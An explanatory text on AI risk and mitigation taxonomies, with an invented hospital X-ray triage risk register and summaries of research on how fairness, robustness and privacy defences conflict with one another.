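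The catalogue lists what experts propose, which may differ from what works. Two documents, from NIST and the British government, supplied 373 of the 831 entries. Most of the documents concern the most capable general-purpose models, so the catalogue includes staged release and whistleblower protection but little specifically for a hospital with an X-ray model. Some common terms also lack a settled meaning. All 13 documents discuss risk management, for example, but define it differently, and in an earlier survey of AI experts, 26% answered "I don't know" to a question about enterprise risk management.

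Only 12% of the entries are technical measures. Testing, the largest subcategory, makes a system safer only if somebody acts on the results. If a hospital measured its unequal false alarm rates every month but only filed the reports, the testing would count as a mitigation in the catalogue, even though patients would get just as many false alarms.

The biggest gap is in the links between mitigations and risks. Saeri and colleagues tried grouping the mitigations by the risk they address, but other groupings fitted more of them. Many mitigation entries do not name a risk. Four of the 13 documents link none of their mitigations to risks, and two link them only indirectly. The researchers call mapping mitigations and risks to each other a critical next step.

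IBM has begun to link risks to mitigations in Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of free tools described by Bagehorn and colleagues. The tools connect each risk to recommended actions and to detectors, which are programs that run beside a model and flag problems such as prompt injection. A language model suggests which risks matter for a particular use. This could save a team much searching, but the team must still check whether the recommended actions work on its own system.

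### A risk register for the triage example

A risk register is a table that lists each risk with its test, its mitigation and the risk that remains after mitigation. The one below covers four risks from the triage example. The example and its limits are invented, and a real hospital would have to justify the limits it chose.

| Risk | Level | Mechanism | Test | Limit (invented) | Mitigation | Residual risk |
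|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal false alarms (8.9% in group A, 20% in group B) | Model, perhaps with a cause in the data | The model separates ill from healthy people less well in group B | False alarm rate in each group | Gap of at most 5 points | More X-rays from group B, then retraining | A smaller gap, and 80 missed cases in group B |
| Fall in correct alarms in group A (50% to 15.5%) | Data (dataset shift) | Pneumonia becomes rarer, falling from 10% to 2% | Share of alarms that are right, every month | At least 30% | Recalibration and a higher threshold | More missed cases |
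| Unequal coverage of prediction sets (92.5% in group A, 80% in group B) | Model (uncertainty) | A single limit on the scores suits the larger group | Coverage in each group | At least 88% in each group | A separate limit on the scores for each group | One set in ten lacks the correct answer |
| Manipulated images | Data and model | Tiny changes to many pixels add up | Attempts to alter a stored image unnoticed | No alteration goes unnoticed | Restricted access and checks that files are unchanged | Insiders, and images from other hospitals |

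Filling in the last column can show that a limit was badly chosen. In the second row, suppose the hospital raises the threshold until 30% of group A's alarms are right, and the group's detection rate falls from 80% to 70% (an invented result). The model now misses 48 of the group's 160 ill people instead of 32, but false alarms fall from 697 to about 261.

The earlier rule for referring cases counted a radiologist's review as 1 unit and an error as 10. On that scale, the new threshold is worthwhile. It saves about 452 units of review, because the total number of alarms, right and wrong, falls from 825 to about 373, and it adds 160 units for 16 more missed cases. If a missed pneumonia counts as 50 units instead, those cases add 800 units, which is more than the review saved. The 30% limit would then do harm, and the hospital should keep the old threshold and accept that most alarms are false.

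For the prediction sets, the mitigation moves errors from group B to group A without reducing the total of 1,000. At present, the sets lack the correct answer for 600 patients in group A and 400 in group B. Separate limits that give 90% coverage in each group would change these figures to 800 and 200. This is fairer to group B, but a hospital that wants fewer errors overall needs a higher coverage target or a better model.

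The test for manipulated images has to match the mitigation. If the hospital restricts access to make an attack less likely, only a test of the access rules can show whether they work. The number of altered X-rays the model gets wrong would stay the same, because the model would not have changed. That number is the right measure if the hospital chooses adversarial training.

This register seriously errs in having no row for the 240 ill patients whom the model misses. Missing them is the worst harm in the example if patients without an alarm go home. A register contains only the risks that somebody thought to name, and four rows can give the impression that the list is complete. The register also needs estimates of likelihood and severity. Without them, manipulated images look as urgent as unequal false alarms, although ordinary errors are much more common.

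### When mitigations conflict

A mitigation for one risk can make another worse. If pneumonia becomes rarer only in group A and the hospital raises a single threshold for everyone, it will miss more ill people in group B, where nothing has changed. Separate thresholds would avoid this, but they have the drawbacks described earlier.

#### Referring cases can widen a gap

Letting a model abstain when it is unsure usually makes its remaining answers more accurate. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested which groups benefit. They used five datasets in which a misleading clue often points to the right answer. In one, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but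 no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained less or even lost accuracy. When the model answered only half of the cases in a task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. In a task with celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell. On the X-rays, it first rose and then fell.

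Letting a model abstain when it is least confident can lower its accuracy on the remaining cases, because a misleading clue can make it confident and wrong. Suppose a model is right about 40 of 100 people in a group, then abstains on the 60 cases where it is least confident. If 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones remain, accuracy drops from 40% to 25%. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions of confidence, abstaining more often steadily raises accuracy for a group if the model is right about more than half of it, and steadily lowers accuracy otherwise.

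The triage example is less worrying. When the model decides every case, it misclassifies 10% of group A and 20% of group B. When radiologists take every case that raises an alarm, the model misclassifies 2.4% and 5.9% of the remaining cases in groups A and B respectively. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 3.5, but the ratio of group B's error rate to group A's rises from 2 to about 2.5. Whether referral has made the system less fair again depends on whether fairness is measured by the difference between the error rates or by their ratio.

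As a remedy, Jones and colleagues also trained models to minimize the average error of the worst-performing group, instead of the average error across everyone. This method needs to know each person's group during training, but not afterwards. Abstaining then improved accuracy at a similar rate in every group, although small gaps remained on the X-rays and one other dataset. A hospital should therefore reduce the gap between groups before it introduces referral.

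#### Adversarial training can protect groups unequally

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compares ordinary training with adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist altered images. It uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs split equally among ten classes. The table shows the two classes with the highest error rates after ordinary training and the two with the lowest.

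| Class | Errors, ordinary training | Errors, adversarial training | Errors under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The ordinary models got every image wrong under attack, so adversarial training helped all four classes. However, cats lost the most accuracy and gained the least protection. The unequal protection is stronger evidence of unfairness than the unequal loss of accuracy, because the error rate roughly tripled for both cats and cars.

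The researchers offer an explanation based on two classes of points, one tightly clustered and the other more spread out and harder to classify. An attack pushes each class towards the other. The boundary that minimises errors under attack lies closer to the spread-out class than the ordinary boundary does, so more of that class ends up on the wrong side. They proved this for a simple artificial dataset, which shows that the effect can occur even when both classes have the same number of examples.

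The experiment tested cats and cars, not groups of people, so it does not show that adversarial training would harm a group of patients. But the hypothetical model already separates ill from healthy people less well in group B, so that group is more likely to be harmed. A hospital could check by measuring the model's performance on both groups before and after adversarial training.

Xu and colleagues also reduced the gap by giving more weight to classes with high error rates. The worst class's error rate fell from 33.8% to 22.5%, while the average rose only from 15.5% to 16.0%. Under attack, however, the model still misclassified 73.3% of the worst class. Later papers disagree about how well such methods work. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) reviewed several and found the fairness of the resulting models still unsatisfactory. *Towards Fairness-Aware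 Adversarial Learning* (2024) reports that two further passes through the training data can make an unfair robust model much fairer with little loss of average accuracy. The question remains open, and *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) takes it up again.

#### Side effects of other defences

Such conflicts are common. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys how defences against one risk affect other risks, and the table gives some of its examples. Differential privacy, in the fourth row, adds noise during training so that no single person's record has much influence on the model.

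| Mitigation | What it is meant to reduce | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Errors on altered inputs | Gaps between groups, leaks of training data |
| Removing outliers | Data poisoning | Gaps between groups, leaks about the remaining records |
| Training for equal treatment of groups | Gaps between groups | Altered inputs, data poisoning, leaks about who was in the training data |
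| Differential privacy | Leaks of training data | Gaps between groups |
| Explanations of each answer | Hidden discrimination | Altered inputs, data poisoning, leaks of training data |

The researchers suggest that many of these effects come from how closely a model fits or memorises its training data. For instance, a model may have to memorise some of a small group's records to treat that group fairly. The decision boundary then runs closer to those records, so an attacker needs a smaller change to push an input across it.

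A mitigation for one risk can also reduce another. In their own experiment, the researchers trained a model on 15,470 census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, then retrained it so that its predictions revealed less about race and sex. They measured fairness by dividing the lower group's selection rate by the higher group's. For race, this figure rose from 46.5% to 93.7%, while accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.0%. The retraining also made it harder to reconstruct a person's data from the model's output. But this benefit disappeared when the model used 20 or 30 facts about each person instead of ten, so a developer could not count on it elsewhere.

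Applying one defence to the data and another during training does not reliably prevent conflicts between them. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, tested the rule that defences applied at different stages do not conflict. They used a score that gives equal weight to pairs that work together and pairs that do not, so guessing would score about 50%. The rule scored 40% on eight combinations from earlier studies and 36% on 30 new ones.

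Their own method is to check whether the later defence removes something the earlier one depends on, or overwrites its changes. For example, some companies mark a model as their own by training it to respond to a secret trigger, much as an attacker plants a backdoor. Adversarial training can weaken that response and so erase the mark. The method is quick because it needs no new experiments. It scored 90% and 86%, but these scores are rough because they come from so few combinations, and the method can still be wrong about a particular system.

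Researchers keep finding new conflicts between mitigations. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) found that, for three general defences against leaks of training data, models that leaked less were also less resistant to altered images. This difference appeared only when the researchers allowed smaller changes to the images, because all the models failed completely at the usual strength of attack. Software such as *Amulet* can help developers test for these effects. In the triage example, the hospital should repeat the tests in every row of its register after each mitigation, including rows the mitigation was not meant to affect.

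### Does using a taxonomy reduce harm?

None of these taxonomies comes with evidence that using it reduced harm. Galdon Clavell and colleagues draw on audits of more than 50 systems in 12 sectors, and their worked case shows that an auditor can get from a named risk to a grade, but not that audited systems harm fewer people. Bagehorn and colleagues describe companies using IBM's catalogue to start conversations about risk, which is useful but doesn't show what resulted. Saeri and colleagues state that their taxonomy does not cover whether the mitigations work, what they cost or how they affect one another.

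Better evidence supports investigating a particular system closely. In the health-cost case, researchers found the fault by comparing the software's scores with patients' medical records, not by working through a taxonomy. Changing what the software predicted then removed most of the bias. A list that included "badly chosen target" might have prompted the developers to look for the fault years earlier, but nobody has tested this.

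It would not be difficult to test whether a taxonomy helps teams find faults. Researchers could give several teams the same model with known faults, let half of them use a taxonomy, and count the faults each team found. To learn whether patients benefit, they would also have to follow hospitals long enough to see whether teams there fixed the faults they found.
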